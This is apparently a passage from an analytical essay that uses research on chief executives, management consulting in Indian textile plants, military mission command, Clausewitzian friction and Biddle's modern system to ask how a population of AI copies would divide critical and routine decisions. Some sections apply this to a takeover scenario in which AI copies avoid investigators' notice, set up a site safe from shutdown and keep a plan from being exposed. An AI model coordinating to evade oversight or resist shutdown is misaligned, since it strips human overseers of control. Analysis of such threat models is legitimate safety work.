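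On average, the identity of a firm's managers explained more than four extra percentage points of the variation in policy, but the effect differed widely between policies. For overhead costs as a share of sales, the explained share of variation rose from 46% to 83%, and chief executives accounted for the whole increase. For the number of other companies a firm bought, the explained share rose from 25% to 36%. Most of that increase came from division heads and chief operating officers, so important decisions weren't confined to the very top. For return on assets, the explained share rose from 72% to 77%.

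Bertrand and Schoar acknowledge that these figures don't establish that the managers caused the differences. A board that has already decided to buy other companies may hire someone known for acquisitions. They therefore repeated the analysis as if each manager had joined the second firm three years early. The similarity between a manager's two firms almost disappeared, which suggests that policies changed only after the manager arrived. But a board might also wait for its new manager before making a change it had already chosen.

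Later evidence also casts doubt on whether chief executives cause changes in firm policy. Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013), in *Managers with and without Style*, found no unusual policy changes when chief executives left for reasons unrelated to the firm's situation, but did find them when the departure was related to it.

But averages can hide large effects in opposite directions. *Good and Bad CEOs* (Jenter, Matveyev and Roth, 2026) studied 152 sudden deaths of chief executives of US public companies. Share prices hardly moved on average over the four days around the announcement. After adjustment for the wider market, though, one company in ten lost at least 13% of its value and one in ten gained at least 11%.

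Those reactions also predicted which companies would fail. Over three years, the third of companies with the worst share price reactions failed 8.5 percentage points more often than similar companies, and the third with the best reactions failed 5.7 points less often. Jenter and colleagues conclude that many chief executives matter a great deal, and that many reduce the value of their firms.

Even so, the importance of chief executives doesn't imply a low q. Chief executives appoint people, set habits and make many small choices as well as a few large ones, and none of these studies separates the effects of the small choices from those of the large ones. A new chief executive may also improve a firm's performance by knowing more, without thinking for longer.

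### What better routines are worth

A field experiment in India tested the effect of routine management more directly. *Impact of Management Consulting on Firm Productivity in India*, by the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action, says the researchers chose 17 large textile firms near Mumbai with 28 plants between them. The factories were often dirty and disorganised, and 19% of their workers spent their time finding and mending faults in the cloth.

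The researchers randomly selected 11 firms for free consulting and used the other six for comparison. Consultants spent a month assessing plants in both groups, then four months helping the selected firms adopt up to 38 basic practices, such as keeping the floor tidy, maintaining machines regularly and reviewing defect records daily. They worked about 75 days in total at each plant that got the full programme.

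Defects fell by roughly half at these plants and output rose by 9.4%. Productivity, or output relative to the labour, materials and other inputs used, rose by 16.6% within a year. The researchers estimated that annual profits rose by about $325,000 per plant. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 17 firms, but random selection makes the cause much easier to identify than in the studies of chief executives.

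The result can support either side of the dispute over AI. Much of a firm's performance depended on small tasks that directors wouldn't normally think about. But the improvement came from a limited amount of expert work that employees then made routine, much as AI copies could follow a stored plan. The firms hadn't adopted the practices earlier mainly because they didn't know about them or doubted they would be profitable, so someone first had to recognise that the usual way of working deserved attention.

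The routines also needed upkeep. *Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) found that nine years after the experiment, the plants had dropped about half the practices but were still clearly better managed than the comparison plants. Firms often blamed changes of manager and directors' lack of time. Copies of an AI model wouldn't lose a procedure when one copy stopped running, but they would still need to detect when the procedure no longer suited the work.

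### Levels of war and mission command

Military writers divide decisions into three levels. Strategy concerns a country's aims in a war and the means it will use. The operational level concerns campaigns, which link a series of battles to those aims. Tactics concern how units fight each battle. In 1940, Germany's decision to attack France was strategic, its choice of a route through the Ardennes forest was operational, and how its soldiers crossed the river Meuse under fire was tactical.

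Modern army doctrine relies on the judgment of subordinates as well as leaders. The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019) tells commanders to state the purpose of an operation, called the commander's intent, and let subordinates decide how to achieve it. Subordinates should understand the intent of commanders two levels above them so that they can still act usefully when the plan fails.

The doctrine grew out of reforms Prussia made after Napoleon defeated it. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, thought no plan was reliable beyond the first major encounter with the enemy. He wanted senior commanders to give only essential orders, because those who intervened constantly took on more work than they could do and made their subordinates less effective. A 1905 US regulation similarly advised that an order should contain everything the subordinate couldn't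 decide alone, and nothing more.

Commanders still keep some decisions for themselves, and the more senior they are, the more time they should spend on future operations. But while management by exception has a factory worker pass an unexpected problem up, mission command often requires the officer on the spot to solve it, because waiting for an answer would take too long and the general knows less about the local situation. An army's critical decisions may therefore be spread across thousands of people.

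Making decisions locally might be easier for AI copies than for soldiers, because a copy can use extended reasoning when it has the time and compute, while a lieutenant can't temporarily gain a general's skill. In Karnofsky's scenario, leaving decisions to local copies could also reduce the number of messages that investigators might notice.

Armies often fall short of the doctrine. General Stephen Townsend said that many soldiers found mission command "confusing or insincere", according to Joint Base Langley-Eustis, a US military base. Senior leaders said mandatory training left junior leaders too few opportunities to lead. Copies of a model wouldn't need years to build trust in one another, but sharing a purpose wouldn't give them judgement they lacked.

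### Friction

The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz gave a reason in *On War* why decisions at the top can't settle everything. He called it friction, meaning the many small difficulties that make real war different from war on paper. Fog can delay a report, and rain can turn a three-hour march into an eight-hour one. A battalion is made up of individuals, and even the least important of them can delay it.

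Friction can ruin a plan that contains no hard decisions, just as small errors add up over many quick steps. Suppose ten battalions must all arrive by dawn and each has a 95% chance of doing so. If the delays are independent, there is only about a 60% chance that all ten will arrive on time, and more thought about where to attack wouldn't improve that chance.

Clausewitz wrote that friction in war isn't concentrated at a few points, as it is in a machine. He also thought practised judgement mattered more in the countless small decisions than in the great ones, because a commander can consult others about the great ones. Applied to AI, his view implies that extended reasoning suits the large decisions, but the small ones depend on good quick responses.

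Clausewitz considered danger and physical exertion perhaps the greatest causes of friction. Neither affects software, so AI copies working together might face much less friction than an army does. They would face more when they relied on human allies, suppliers and builders, as the AIs in Karnofsky's scenario do when they set up a site safe from shutdown.

### Skilled execution or one decisive choice

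The political scientist Stephen Biddle argues in his 2004 book *Military Power* that the way armies use their forces often matters more than their numbers or technology. He says successful armies since the First World War have relied on a set of methods called the modern system. Attackers spread out, use cover and move in small independent units, with some firing to keep the defenders' heads down while others advance. Defenders hide, arrange their positions in depth and keep reserves. The system is hard to learn, and many armies never master it.

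One of Biddle's cases is Operation Goodwood in July 1944. British forces in Normandy had air superiority and far more tanks than the Germans, but they attacked in dense formations against a deep defence. They lost hundreds of tanks and didn't break through. If he is right, a general can choose well where to attack and still gain little when the troops can't carry out the plan. His argument also covers large decisions, since commanders choose how deep to make a defence and how many reserves to keep.

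The German campaign of 1940 seems to show the opposite. An earlier plan directed the main attack through central Belgium, where the Allies expected it and sent many of their best troops. The revised plan sent most of the armoured divisions through the Ardennes, which the French defended lightly. The Germans reached the Channel within eleven days, cut off the Allied armies to the north, and forced France to sign an armistice after six weeks.

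But the plan also needed skilled execution. At Sedan, small groups of infantry and engineers crossed the Meuse in rubber boats and captured French bunkers. If they had failed, the French would have had more time to bring up reserves, and historians might now call the Ardennes route reckless.

Good execution alone isn't enough either. In March 1918, German troops using many of the methods Biddle describes broke through British lines and advanced up to 40 miles. But they didn't capture the important railway centre of Amiens, and Germany lost the war that year.

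The value of a good plan can depend on the skill of the troops carrying it out. Suppose a good plan succeeds 80% of the time with skilled troops and 20% with poor ones, while a bad plan succeeds 20% of the time with skilled troops and 5% with poor ones. Choosing the good plan then raises the chance of success by 60 percentage points for the skilled army but only 15 for the poor one. Likewise, extended reasoning about an AI population's main decisions would help most if its quick responses were already good.

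We can't get a value for q from history, because writers pick out the decisive choices afterwards. They rarely count the many other choices that looked just as important at the time but made no difference.

### When the lower ranks miss an exception

Copies of an AI could share goals and knowledge more easily than soldiers or employees can. They start with the same training, can read the same instructions within seconds, and don't compete for promotion. These advantages would reduce the misunderstandings that slow human hierarchies, though the copies would also tend to misunderstand an instruction in the same way.

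Dividing decisions the way firms and armies do wouldn't solve the problem of detecting which ones are critical. Workers in Garicano's model know when they can't solve a problem, and officers under mission command are supposed to notice when their orders no longer fit. In AI systems that combine a cheap model with an expensive one, the cheap model can fail to detect when it needs help. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, called its stronger adviser too rarely and too late.

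Missed exceptions can also make a hierarchy appear to work better than it does. Suppose 10,000 copies each handle one problem an hour, and 1% of the problems are exceptions. If the copies recognise only 80 of the 100 exceptions, they give the other 20 quick responses. The copies doing extended reasoning then have a fifth less work than they should, so the population seems to have spare capacity. If opponents probe for weaknesses and create exceptions that look ordinary, the number missed could rise while the recorded workload stayed the same.

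Senior copies could look for missed exceptions by checking a random sample of the work that others treated as routine. If they checked 1% of it, they would find about one missed exception every five hours, out of about 100 missed in that time. That might be enough to correct a fault in ordinary business, but the discovery would probably come too late if a single missed exception could expose the whole plan.
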